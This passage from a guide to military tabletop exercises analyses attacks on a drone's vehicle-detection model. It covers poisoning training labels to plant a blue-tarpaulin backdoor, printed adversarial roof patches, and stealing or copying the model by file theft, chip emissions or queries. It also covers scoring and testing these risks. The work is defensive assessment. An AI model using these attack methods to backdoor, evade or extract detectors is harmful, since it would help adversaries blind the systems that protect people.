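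The method's score was how often it rated a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on the vehicle images. On everyday photographs scaled to 320 by 320 pixels, it scored 0.97 for patches 25 pixels wide but only 0.50 for patches 10 pixels wide. Half of the images in these tests were poisoned, so searching a mostly clean dataset should produce many more false alarms for each poisoned image found.

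This method would not work against the attack in the table, because the attacker never edits an image. Other defences look for backdoors by examining how the trained detector behaves, but Zhao and colleagues report that their attack evaded three of them. *BadDet+* also notes that researchers have proposed few effective defences for detectors.

Digital signatures and checksums, which Smith and Ingram recommend for pretrained models, show whether a file has changed since its publisher released it. They would detect a model file swapped by an attacker on a maintenance laptop, but not a backdoor that was already there when the developer signed the file.

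The program office's sample check is more promising because the checker looks at the labels themselves. If the attacker has altered 1.5% of the images, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a random sample of 100 has a 78% chance of including at least one altered image. If the attacker needs to alter only 0.25%, the chance falls to 22%. The checker must then notice that a box is missing and suspect tampering rather than a labeller's mistake. Having a second contractor label the same sample independently would at least make missing boxes easier to spot.

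The drone program could also run its own copy of the current detector on the new images and compare the boxes with the contractor's labels, though this method is untested. Reviewers would start with vehicles that the detector marked and the contractor did not. If many of these vehicles had blue tarpaulins, the pattern would be easy to notice. But the method works only if the current detector has not been poisoned too.

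### What the teams can settle by talking

The exercise suits questions about people and records. The contractor can say who can change a label after a supervisor approves it, and whether the system logs the change. The developer can say whether it records which images and labels went into each model version, whether the contractor labels the test images, and whether each update starts from the previous model. Maintainers can say how long it would take to put last quarter's version on a drone. If nobody can answer one of these questions, the teams have found a weakness without proving that an attack would work. They can recommend keeping dated, read-only copies of each quarter's labels and rehearsing a return to an older model.

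Discussion cannot reveal whether the current detector is poisoned. The department normally responds to an uncertain finding with testing, which can demonstrate a backdoor if testers happen on the trigger. Finding nothing doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the testers may not have tried the right object.

The teams also can't work out how many labels the attack would need to alter. An opposing force member who has read Zhao and colleagues might suggest 1% of the images, and an engineer who has read Liezenga and colleagues might answer that even 20% would barely work. The developer can find out by poisoning a copy of the detector. The developer would delete the boxes around vehicles with tarpaulins in 50 images, then 200, then 1,000, retrain the copy each time, and measure how often the copy misses such vehicles in video from the drone's altitude. The program office could run its sample check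 on the same altered labels without telling the checkers which ones they were. The recommendation for M5A1V1 should therefore be to test, and the row should include this experiment.

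## Evasion as an exercise scenario

The leader's driver may be able to evade the detector without the labelling contractor. An attacker could find a pattern that the current version already handles badly, print it, and stick it to the roof of the car, instead of waiting a quarter for the detector to learn to overlook blue tarpaulins. This attack does not require breaking into the drone or the ground station. Since a tabletop exercise mostly examines break-ins, the teams may disagree about whether to include it.

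### How a pattern can hide a car

A detector scores each part of an image on how closely it resembles a vehicle and draws a box wherever the score passes a threshold. To hide a car, an attacker only has to push its score below the threshold.

An attacker with the model file can run much the same calculation as in training, but with the parameters fixed and the image free to change. The result shows, for each pixel, whether slightly brightening or darkening it would lower the car's score.

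Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a person would hardly notice a change of 0.01 in each. But if every change lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01. Real detectors are far more complicated, but they respond to small changes in roughly this way. Ordinary training does little to prevent this because almost none of the training images were designed to lower the score.

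A printed patch concentrates the changes in a small area, where it can alter each pixel as much as the printer's inks allow. It also has to work in images that the attacker cannot predict, so attackers optimise it over many pictures with different angles, sizes and brightness. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured how much this requirement lowers the success rate, using simulated aerial images and a model that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Attacks with a separate patch fitted to each of 24 images all succeeded, while a single patch designed for all vehicles succeeded in 42% of the same images.

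### Patches, camouflage and ordinary disguise

An attacker who can alter an image after the camera captures it can make changes too small to notice. On the drone, this requires breaking into the link between the camera and the onboard computer, which is an ordinary intrusion. An intruder there could also delete the detection boxes or freeze the video, so subtle pixel changes would seldom be worth the effort.

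Adversarial patches and camouflage change the scene itself, so they have to work after printing, in sunlight and haze, and through a camera that blurs fine detail. A patch covers a limited area, such as a car's roof, while camouflage covers most of the vehicle. Camouflage can therefore work from more angles, but it takes longer to apply and remove.

A net over the car and an inflatable truck beside it are ordinary forms of deception that fool people as well as detectors. A patch targets the detector, and a person watching the video would still see a car with something odd on its roof. The distinction is less clear for the clothing patterns in *VFACamou* (2026), which are designed to defeat drone surveillance but reportedly also make the wearer harder for human observers to find.

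### What trials from above have found

Researchers first tried printed attacks at ground level, on road signs and against systems that detect people. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) extended them to a car detector in aerial scenes. They called such attacks a realistic threat but found that the effect depended on distance, lighting, weather and season.

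Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a patch on a car's roof with printed strips on the ground around it. When they added the patterns to images digitally, the strips cut the detector's confidence that it had found an object by 86%, and the roof patch cut it by 73%. Random patterns in the same places cut it by 21% and 29%.

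In tests with real cars, the roof patch worked better than the strips. Viewed from a height of about 40 metres, a patch of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, while the strips left it at 43% in one test and 75% in another. Results for the roof patch varied more when a drone viewed it from 60 metres, with confidence ranging from 21% to 75% of normal. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. However, their table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, so the measurements may come from the 2021 trial and should not count as independent confirmation. The figures are also averages of the detector's confidence, which don't show how often it missed a car.

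Shrestha and colleagues had less success. They printed a roof decal, put it on two die-cast model cars, and photographed them from distances equivalent to heights of 12 to 49 metres. In the 21 pairs of photographs within their simulated height range, the detector found the car every time, with or without the decal. The decal succeeded only at closer distances than that range.

The decal failed in all 21 pairs. Shrestha and colleagues give 13.3% as an upper limit on its success rate, because a decal that worked that often would fail 21 times in a row about one time in 20. But the 21 pairs came from only seven independent poses. Counting each pose once raises the limit to 35%, so the trial doesn't rule out a decal that works one time in four.

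Most of the other recent trials on vehicles also used models:

- *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% against three groups of detectors, using camouflage on a 1:18 model car. It attributes the decline from simulation mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.
- *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a test with an 18-centimetre printed car in front of photographs projected onto a whiteboard. There were too few images for a reliable accuracy score.
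- *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes tests on 1:24 models. In the accompanying simulations, the camera was never more than 60 degrees above the horizontal, so it never looked straight down.

A photograph of a model car taken from a few metres away contains no haze and little camera shake. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) reports poor physical-world results for existing camouflage methods but good results for its own patterns, which a user can print and apply to a real vehicle.

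### Distance, angle, light and an unknown model

In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues' decal succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Its success rate was 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of straight down, and zero when the camera was tilted more than 60 degrees from straight down. Lighting mattered less, with success rates of 17% in the morning, 12% at midday and 11% in the evening.

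These rates are for the model that labels every pixel. Against four detectors that draw boxes around objects, the decal beat an ordinary decal of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points. Much of the apparent effect came from putting any object on the roof, so a trial without an ordinary decal for comparison could easily overstate the threat.

The ground covered by each pixel is a better measure of visible detail than altitude. The example drone films from at least 10,000 feet above the camp, but a long lens can make up for much of that height. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decal for 5.6 centimetres per pixel, which would make a 1.2-metre sheet about 21 pixels long. If the operator zooms out until each pixel covers 30 centimetres, the sheet is only four pixels long and most of its pattern disappears.

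Operators depend most on the detector's boxes when they are zoomed out to watch the whole camp, which is also when the patch is least likely to work. When they zoom in on the car, the detector can resolve the pattern better, but the operators can see the car for themselves. The attack is most dangerous at zoom settings in between, if there are any where the detector can still resolve the pattern and the operators still need the boxes.

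When a drone is 10,000 feet above the level of the camp and about 3.3 miles to one side, its camera must point 60 degrees from vertical to see the camp. A drone that keeps well away to avoid being heard might therefore never get a good view of a roof patch.

An attacker without the detector's parameters can design a patch on a similar model, and the patch may also fool the detector. Elie Alhajjar of the Army Cyber Institute reports in AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security* that the institute's researchers have demonstrated this many times. How well a patch will work on another model is hard to predict. Shrestha and colleagues tested their decal on pixel-labelling models they had not used to design it, and it beat an ordinary decal by anywhere from almost nothing to 60 percentage points. Some of those models were more vulnerable than the one they had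 designed it for. The operational team therefore can't assume that keeping the model secret will protect it, especially as the drone's developer started from a public model that the attacker can also download.

### The attack in the analysis table

The row below uses the same goal as the poisoning attack, because the intended effect on the mission is the same.

| Column | Effect: M5A2V1 |
|---|---|
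| Goal | Keep the detector from marking the leader's car |
| Attack method | Printed pattern on the roof |
| Attack description | The attacker designs a pattern that lowers the detector's score for a car and prints it on a sheet of vinyl. The driver sticks it to the roof before the visit. |
| Assumptions | The attacker has the detector's parameters or a similar model. The pattern survives printing and is still visible to the camera from the drone's height and angle. It works in most video frames as the car approaches. |
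| When in the mission timeline | When the car comes into view |
| Possible outcome or impact | The car gets no box, or a box that comes and goes. The detector marks other vehicles as usual. |
| Operational impact | Operators may be watching another part of the camp when the leader gets out. |
| Mitigations in place | Operators can watch the video without boxes. |

An operator would see something unusual only when looking at the right part of the video, where a car with a strangely patterned roof would have no box while other vehicles did. The missing box would look like one of the detector's usual misses, and the pattern might not mean much to an operator who hadn't been told that such patterns can affect the detector.

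A flickering box would be a better clue. Shrestha and colleagues illustrate successful attacks on a detector in which the car's score dropped from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, just under the threshold. As the drone circles, a slight change of angle could push the score back over the threshold and make the box reappear. The display could show detections just under the threshold as faint boxes, but this would produce more false alarms. Woo and Lee also suggest checking detections for consistency across video frames, which might catch a car whose box disappears while the car is still in view.

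The access tab is harder to fill in because the evasion attacker doesn't enter a network, move between computers or send commands. The poisoning attack, by contrast, began with a stolen password at the contractor. If the control team leaves the tab blank, a reader may think it is unfinished and drop the attack. But inventing an intrusion to fill the gap would steer the teams towards the wrong defences, as it would for the poisoning attack.

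### Whose problem is it?

The sample rules in the department's tabletop guide exclude kinetic attack, meaning physical force such as missiles, and electronic warfare, such as jamming. Neither exclusion covers a patch painted on a roof, which is closer to camouflage or deception. The Marine Corps thesis *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021) treats attacks on machine learning as a form of military deception. Cyber testers could reasonably leave the patch to deception specialists, who could reasonably regard a detector's failures as a software problem, in which case nobody would assess the patch.

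The main argument for including the patch is that it affects the same model and does the same damage to the mission as attacks that clearly belong in the exercise. Suppose the detector misses the leader's car because of a tarpaulin on its roof. The exercise covers the attack if the attacker altered the training labels, but a strict reading of the rules excludes it if the attacker printed a pattern on the tarpaulin that fools the detector, even though the operators face the same problem. The operators are also already in the room and can explain how much they rely on the detector's boxes. The Department of War expects adversaries to coordinate cyberattacks with kinetic and electronic attacks, so real attackers are unlikely to limit themselves to the kinds of attack an exercise covers.

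There are also good reasons to leave evasion out. An exercise lasts a few days, and working on vinyl patches leaves less time for the ground station's network. People who are experienced in attacking networks may know little about image models, so they may only be able to guess whether a patch would work. The scope could also keep growing, because if paint counts, someone will ask whether nets, smoke and parking under trees do too.

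The control team can answer the last objection by asking whether the attack would still work with the detector switched off. A net over the car would still hide it, so the team can leave nets to whoever assesses ordinary concealment. They can keep the patch in the exercise because it works only against the detector.

The team should then ask what the attacker needs from the program. If the attacker designs the patch using a model file stolen from the contractor, the theft is a cyberattack, and the patch should go in the analysis table with the theft as its access row. A patch designed entirely on public models is a harder case. The control team should find out whether another assessment will cover it, and get a name and a date. If another assessment will cover it, the team can pass on its assumptions and record the handover. Otherwise, it should keep the attack as a single row, limit the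 discussion to about an hour, and borrow an image-model specialist for that time.

### How DARPA draws the line

SABER is a program at DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, to build a red team that attacks military AI under realistic conditions. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) counts an attack as in scope if it degrades the AI, whether through physical objects, hacking or electronic warfare, so a conventional cyberattack that has no effect on the AI is out of scope. Adversarial patches and backdoor triggers share one entry in Bastian's diagram of where an attacker could interfere with a system.

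DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also treats placing a patch in the environment as a way of gaining access. A tabletop exercise could do the same by listing "object placed in the camera's view" in the access row for the roof patch. The teams could then discuss who could place it there.

According to *SABER*, DARPA's web page for the program of that name, these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month series of exercises to address this. Bastian, who manages the program, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that it would begin with four months of planning, followed by nine months of tests on ground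 vehicles and then similar tests on drones.

The red team's access to the systems it attacks will range from full knowledge of the model to very little. It will have to deal with several kinds of sensor, and DARPA will judge it partly by its effect on a human supervisor's decisions. That measure is close to what the example mission needs, since the model's failure to draw a box around the car matters only if the operator misses the car too.

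DARPA's planned score for the red team combines damage, speed and cost:

R = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a common range, and the θ values are weights that add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team. But for the drone exercise, Bastian's slides use the mission failure rate in place of performance under attack. Taken literally, this would lower the red team's score when the red team made more missions fail. DARPA may have corrected this since March 2025.

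The contracts are recent. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the 24 months began around the time of these awards, the drone exercise would start in spring 2027 at the earliest. DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet. It may never release much detail, because participants in the exercises need Secret clearances and DARPA reviews their publications before release.

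### What needs a flight

For now, a program with an onboard detector has to find its own answers, and the teams can get some of them through discussion. Operators can say how far they zoom out to watch the whole camp and how long they might go without checking an area that has no detection boxes. Engineers can say how many centimetres each pixel covers at that zoom level. If a roof sheet would be only four pixels wide whenever the operators depend on the detector, the teams may be able to rank the attack low without a trial.

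If the answer is less clear, only a physical trial can show whether a patch works on this detector, through this camera, at this distance. Testers could start cheaply by adding patches to recorded video. Success on video would not prove much, given how differently Woo and Lee's patterns performed outdoors. Failure might only mean that the patch was badly designed. Shrestha and colleagues raised their attack's success rate against one model from 0.5% to 5.9% by fixing faults in their own method.

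For the flight, the testers would need to film real cars, each with the patch, with an ordinary printed sheet of the same size, and with a bare roof. They should vary the zoom, the angle and the time of day. They should also test one patch designed with the detector's parameters and another designed only with the public model the detector was built from, since an attacker could make the second without stealing anything. Operators should watch some of the video without knowing which car to look for.

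The number of passes matters more than the number of video frames, because consecutive frames show nearly the same view. The patch would have to fail 59 independent times in a row for testers to show that it works less than 5% of the time, by the same calculation that gave the 13.3% limit.

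## Model extraction as an exercise scenario

An attacker with a copy of the detector can test a printed patch for the roof of the leader's car before the visit. The attacker can take the model file or build a working copy from the detector's outputs. Both are forms of model extraction, although *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) uses that term only for copying by query and calls taking the file "direct model theft". The two methods require different access and different defences, so the teams should put them in separate rows.

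### Taking the stored model

An intruder on any ground computer that holds the model file can copy the exact parameters without understanding machine learning.

An attacker may be able to copy the same file from a crashed drone if its storage is unencrypted. Encryption makes this harder, but the onboard computer has to decrypt the model to run it, and its electronics give off signals as it works. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered parameters from such signals on Nvidia Jetson computers, small machines for running models on devices such as cameras and drones. The chip calculates each weighted sum in steps, and each step depends on only a few parameters. The attacker guesses a parameter, predicts the signal the step would produce, and keeps the guess that best matches measurements taken over many inputs.

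Measuring took ten days on an older Jetson and one day on a newer one, plus a day or two to align the recordings. Each parameter then took five or six minutes to recover. At five minutes each, a small detector with three million parameters would take over 28 years, or about ten days if the attacker could run 1,000 analyses at once. The attacker also needs an identical device to practise on and must know the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers). Learning the architecture may not be much of an obstacle, because in a related paper, *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues used a Jetson Nano's emissions to tell 15 common architectures apart. Nvidia advised preventing physical access, but that doesn't help once a drone has come down near the camp.

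### Building a copy from the model's answers

An attacker can copy a detector by querying it with images, recording the boxes it returns, and using them as labels to train a substitute. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) treats the number of queries as the main measure of what such an attacker can do.

A substitute model can perform a task well without closely copying the original. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) trained a substitute that was 83% accurate, against the original's 81%, but agreed with the original on only 73% of images. This rate of agreement, called fidelity, matters more than accuracy to someone planning an evasion attack, because they want to know where the original goes wrong.

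An attacker can make few useful queries to a drone in flight. An enemy on the ground could drive vehicles past it and watch whether it changed course, but its reactions would be rare and ambiguous. Anyone who could read the video feed would learn more, because the drone draws its detection boxes on the video before transmitting it. But most of the images would show the same camp, so they would add little new information.

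The labelling contractor is a much richer source, because an intruder there could submit images to the detector that its staff use to draft bounding boxes. If the contractor keeps the drafts, the intruder could copy thousands of images with the detector's answers without querying it at all. A recovered drone that works may be even better, since nobody can limit or log what the enemy feeds into its computer. At ten images a second, 10,000 queries would take about 17 minutes.

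### How many queries a copy takes

The closest experiment to the drone example is an older one, *MEAOD* (2023), in which Li, Shi and colleagues copied object detectors trained on driving scenes and everyday photographs. They picked images on which their substitute's predictions were least certain, added web images of rare objects, and sent 10,000 images in all to the original. The substitutes reached 65% to 85% of the original's accuracy. Using more queries, up to 25,000, raised this to about 86% at most. Training a substitute for the driving scenes took 27 to 28 hours on two graphics cards, compared with 81 to 127 hours for the originals.

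Having suitable images mattered more than knowing the original's architecture. Detectors usually return nothing for unrelated images, so an attacker would need aerial pictures of vehicles. But the substitutes did better when Li and colleagues copied only the most common categories, which may help the drone's attacker, who cares only about vehicles. The study measured accuracy but not fidelity, so its results don't show how many of the original's mistakes the substitutes shared.

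More recent experiments mostly copy classifiers, which name what is in an image without drawing boxes. Raj and Varma used 5,000 queries that returned only a label. On a simple set of ten categories, their substitute agreed with the original on 94% of images when the original was built from a large public model, and on 73% when it was built from a smaller, conventional one. On photographs of indoor scenes, agreement fell to 61% and 40%. They think models built from large public ones are easier to copy because the attacker can start from a large public model too. The drone's developer also started from a public model.

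According to *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), its extraction attack is the first to work with fewer than 2,500 queries and none of the original data. An intruder at the labelling contractor would have that data anyway.

An attacker can also get quite far with no queries. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, trained a substitute on artificial images from a public image generator. It classified 80.6% of test images correctly before they had sent the target any queries. After 200,000 queries it reached 87.9%, against 93% for the target. The images were tiny pictures of everyday things, but the same is probably true of vehicles, so an enemy could train a decent vehicle detector without any access to the drone's. Queries would mainly help it copy the peculiarities of the drone's detector.

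### Whether an attack on the copy works on the original

With the exact file, the attacker can design a patch against the real detector. Woo and Lee assumed this level of knowledge and described it as a way to find the upper bound of a detector's vulnerability. Their attacker therefore already had everything a theft could provide, and the results outdoors were still mixed.

An attack designed on a substitute model must also work on the original. Shi and colleagues tested this after 150,000 label-only queries on the ten-category pictures. Their attacks fooled the original 64% to 71% of the time, compared with 33% to 55% for the best earlier method. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a success rate of 98.68%.

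The most systematic evidence comes from models that detect faked photographs of people. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 such models, designed attacks on each and tested those attacks on all the others. On average, attacks succeeded 7% of the time with the weaker of two methods and 20% with the stronger. A shared architecture added 22 percentage points under the weaker method. Under the stronger one, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training data added 19. A stolen model file has the same architecture, pretraining and training data as the drone's detector, whereas a substitute trained by querying the detector might share none of them.

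Mamede and colleagues also found that at least one attack from a pool of models worked 64% of the time when the pool excluded models with the target's architecture or its full training data. An attacker who can't test against the target doesn't know which attack will work, and the driver can put only one patch on the roof. With a good copy of the target, the attacker could try hundreds of patches offline and print the best one.

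Those attacks used faint digital changes, which are easier to get right than a printed patch. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that printed patches transferred between two quite different families of detector, in both directions. The evidence for aerial vehicle detectors is thinner.

A stolen copy may still be useful after quarterly retraining. The new version would normally share the old one's architecture, public starting model and much of its training data, and the same similarities helped attacks transfer between the deepfake detectors.

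### A theft that does no damage today

Model extraction fits under Mission 8 in the Department of War's sample objectives for the opposing force, an exfiltration mission that involves sending data to foreign nationals without detection.

| Column | Effect: M8A1V1 | Effect: M8A2V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain the detector's parameters | Obtain a working copy of the detector |
| Attack method | Copy the model file from the contractor's server | Query a recovered drone |
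| Attack description | The attacker logs in with a stolen password and copies the file. | The attacker restarts the onboard computer, submits aerial images and trains a substitute on the boxes. |
| Assumptions | The file is unencrypted, or the key is on the same server. | The computer survives the crash and still runs the detector. The attacker has suitable images. |
| When in the mission timeline | Any time after the contractor receives the current version | After a crash on this mission or an earlier one |
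| Possible outcome or impact | The attacker can test patches against the exact model. | The attacker can test patches against an approximate model. |
| Operational impact | None on this mission | None from the copy on this mission |
| Mitigations in place | Passwords on the contractor's network | Unknown until engineers explain what the drone does with its storage after a crash |

The impact score in the Department of War's sample rubric follows the secrecy rules, so it is a poor guide to what an enemy can do with a detector. Lost data scores from 1, if nothing has leaked, to 5, if the data is classified. Controlled unclassified information scores 3, or 4 if it concerns new technology. A classified maintenance schedule would therefore score 5, while an unclassified model file that helps an enemy hide vehicles from every drone in the fleet might score 3. If the recovered drone's storage stays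 encrypted, someone could even argue that no data has leaked and give the substitute model a 1.

The attack would also score 1 in the rubric's other columns, for delay and system performance, because the operators still get their video and boxes. The damage comes on later missions, including those of other units that use the same model. The Department of War notes elsewhere in the guide that exfiltration often also affects other systems, some of them outside the exercise's scope.

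Since the rubric is only a sample, the control team can add a column for what the stolen data lets an enemy do, ranging from "nothing new" to "defeat a critical function wherever the model is in use". The guide also lets analysts record different impacts under different operational assumptions, so they could score the theft for the current mission and again for one next month, when the enemy has had time to use the copied model.

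The program may also need to reconsider how it protects the model file. In its tailoring guide for AI systems, the Department of Defense calls for protecting the confidentiality of AI systems and their training data, inputs and outputs. It recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least at every re-authorization to check whether the system belongs at a different impact level. The drone's review could also cover the model file.

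### Linking the theft to the patch

The opposing force presents each attack separately so that the teams can find mitigations for each step and reuse steps in other attacks. But the likelihood of the roof patch depends on the theft. Suppose the attacker has probability *c* of getting a copy, a patch designed on the copy works with probability *a*, and one designed on a public model works with probability *b*. The overall chance of success is:

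*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*

With invented values of *c* = 30%, *a* = 60% and *b* = 20%, this comes to 18% + 14% = 32%. Preventing the theft would lower it to 20%, a reduction of 12 percentage points. The reduction equals *c*(*a* − *b*), so protecting the file does little against evasion if a public model is almost as useful to the attacker.

The evasion row, M5A2V1, currently covers an attacker who has either the detector's parameters or a similar model. The teams should split it, keeping M5A2V1 for a patch designed on a public model and adding M5A2V2 for one designed on a copy of the detector. An optional column in the analysis table adjusts an attack's likelihood for the difficulty of gaining access and completing other necessary steps. If the opposing force's leader gives M5A2V2 a likelihood of 4 for an attacker who already has the file, but the theft itself (M8A1V1) gets only a 2, this column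 could reduce the 4 to a 2. The entry should name M8A1V1 as the reason, so that if the contractor later loses control of the file, the teams know to revise the score for M5A2V2 too.

Even with this note, the connection between the theft and the patch can be hard to see in the risk matrix. The theft may look likely but harmless, while the patch may look unlikely despite the harm it would cause. If the analysts group attacks by the opposing force's objectives, the two will be on separate matrices.

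The remedy is the vignette, a story combining several attacks that the leaders of the control and opposing force teams write for the final report. One could begin with the password stolen from the contractor. The intruder copies the model file, spends a month testing patches on it and sends the best design to the leader's driver. On the day of the visit, the model draws no box around the car, and the operators are watching another part of the camp. The poisoning vignette could begin with the same password, which would show the program's leaders that securing one network makes both attacks harder. The team leaders choose attacks for the vignettes only when the analysis is well under way, so the analysts should not discard the theft before then for having no impact.

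### Making the detector harder to copy

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies. The developer could run the detector itself and send draft boxes to the contractor, who would no longer need the file. Maintainers could delete it from their laptops after loading a drone.

Limiting queries is harder. Methods that look for suspicious query patterns first need to collect enough queries from each user, as *FlowGuard* (2026) points out. The contractor's staff have good reason to submit thousands of images each quarter, so an intruder using their accounts might not stand out. This monitoring also would not cover a drone in enemy hands.

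The developer could also reveal less in each answer. Confidence scores help an attacker learn more from every query, so the developer could remove them from the contractor's drafts. However, *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* notes that an attacker can still copy a model from labels alone by using more queries. Li and colleagues suggest randomly lowering the scores of some good detections, so that an attacker who filters out weak detections would discard them too. They admit that this could also affect ordinary users. On the drone, it could make the operators miss vehicles.

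### After a drone is lost

The teams can settle most questions about access by talking. Engineers can list every copy of the file and say which are encrypted and where the keys are. The contractor can say who can run the detector and whether anyone reviews the logs. The Department of War recommends including anti-tamper specialists in the operational team. These specialists may know whether the drone erases its storage when it loses contact, and whether the erasure would still work after a crash.

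The operational team should also talk through a crash on the first night. The replacement drone carries the same detector, but the enemy would need time to recover the wreck, copy the model and design a patch to fool it, so the unit could probably finish the 24-hour mission as planned. The problem comes in the following weeks, when someone has to decide that the model is compromised, warn other units that use it and tell operators to rely less on the detector's boxes. If nobody has that job, the teams have found a gap that they can confirm without testing.

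Discussion alone can't show how much a copy would help an attacker. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends testing a model with attacks from more than two substitutes, including at least one very similar to the model and one much less similar. The evasion flight trial already needs patches designed on the exact file and on the public starting model. Testers could add patches designed on last quarter's version and on a substitute trained on 10,000 of the detector's outputs, then compare them all on the current version before choosing which to print.

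The difference between the results for the exact file and the public model would give a rough estimate of *a* − *b*, and so of the benefit of protecting the file. The result for last quarter's version would show whether the program can recover from a theft by waiting for the next update. If patches made from the old version work nearly as well as those made from the exact file, the developer will have to change more than the training data.

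## Scoring the attacks and choosing what to test

Testing the poisoning, evasion and extraction scenarios would require retrained copies of the detector, flights over patched cars, and patches made from several models. Few programs could afford all of that, so a small group from the three teams scores each attack from 1 to 5 for mission impact and for likelihood. The Department of War expects this analysis to take 30 to 60 days, usually with three working meetings, and calls it the most important part of the exercise.

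### The impact scale

The department's sample scale covers delay, loss of function and loss of data.

| Score | Unit's ability to do the mission | Delay | System performance | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | Over 2.5 hours | Severe effect or total loss of function | Classified |
| 4 | None to partial | 1 to 2.5 hours | Major loss of function | Controlled unclassified, on new technology |
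| 3 | Partial | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Partial loss of function | Controlled unclassified |
| 2 | Partial to full | 5 to 30 minutes | Marginal effect | Publicly accessible |
| 1 | Full | Under 5 minutes | No effect | None |

The control team drafts the scoring scale before the exercise, and the operational team refines it. Afterwards, the operational team's leader applies it to every attack that affects the mission. The Department of War warns that the longer the team waits to settle the scale, the more it risks adjusting scores to fit what it already believes about the system.

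The drone exercise's scoring table needs at least one more column. A detector that misses the leader's car causes no delay and loses no data, so the miss can only be scored under system performance. That column has no numbers to separate a "partial" loss from a "major" one.

### Likelihood usually means feasibility

In a tabletop exercise, an attack's likelihood score usually measures technical feasibility, meaning how much the attack would cost and whether it would work. The Department of War tells analysts that the score does not assess the enemy's intent or the probability of attack. A 5 for the roof patch would mean that the patch is cheap and effective, even if no enemy has thought of printing one. Programs with dedicated intelligence support can raise or lower the score to reflect what an adversary is likely to target.

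The department's sample rubric combines attack cost, or level of effort, with the chance of success. The opposing force team's leader fills in both and must explain them well enough for a tester to follow, which takes more than writing "easy" or "moderate."

*Widget Deliveries Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Methodology* (Wiehe and Farnsworth, 2020) gives a more detailed rubric for a fictional drone delivery company. The easiest attacks need no network access, physical access or user privileges, and can start at any time. The hardest need direct access to the target, administrator privileges and a time window that the attacker cannot predict. By these criteria, the roof patch gets the top rating for ease of access, because the attacker never touches the system. The patch was awkward to record because its access row was empty, but needing no access makes it more dangerous.

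The grid below, adapted from Wiehe and Farnsworth, combines two ratings into a likelihood. The percentages are invented for the drone exercise.

| Cost to the attacker | Under 10% chance of success | 10–34% | 35–64% | 65–89% | 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Low | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Moderate | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Very high | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

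AI agents are lowering the cost of intrusions, so the teams should check that their cost ratings are up to date.

Behind the two scores is a general formula in the department's guide:

Risk = f(threat, vulnerability, impact)

The f only means "depends on". The Department of War does not specify how to combine the factors, except that without a threat or a vulnerability the risk would be zero. Each factor has its own list of subfactors:

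- **Threat:** the attacker, motive, target, access, capabilities and level of effort.
- **Vulnerability:** how findable, penetrable, corruptible, concealable and irreversible it is.
- **Impact:** the system's susceptibility, the duration of the effect and how critical the function is to the mission.

The lists are useful as prompts. "Concealable" should remind the teams that a model with a backdoor can still score well on tests, and "irreversible" that altered labels may stay in the training data. The attacks also differ in duration, since a vinyl patch matters for one visit but a backdoor may last through several quarterly updates.

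The department is not quite consistent about threat. It says that analysts typically leave threat out of likelihood, yet it lists level of effort under threat, and level of effort is half of the sample rubric. Analysts actually leave out motive and choice of target. Elsewhere in the guide, the department wants testing to concentrate on attacks that an adversary has both the capability and the intent to carry out. The matrix doesn't measure intent, so a program should ask intelligence analysts about it before paying for a flight.

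### When the detector fails only some of the time

The sample scale suits a component that stops working. Attacks on a model often leave it working less well, and only on certain inputs.

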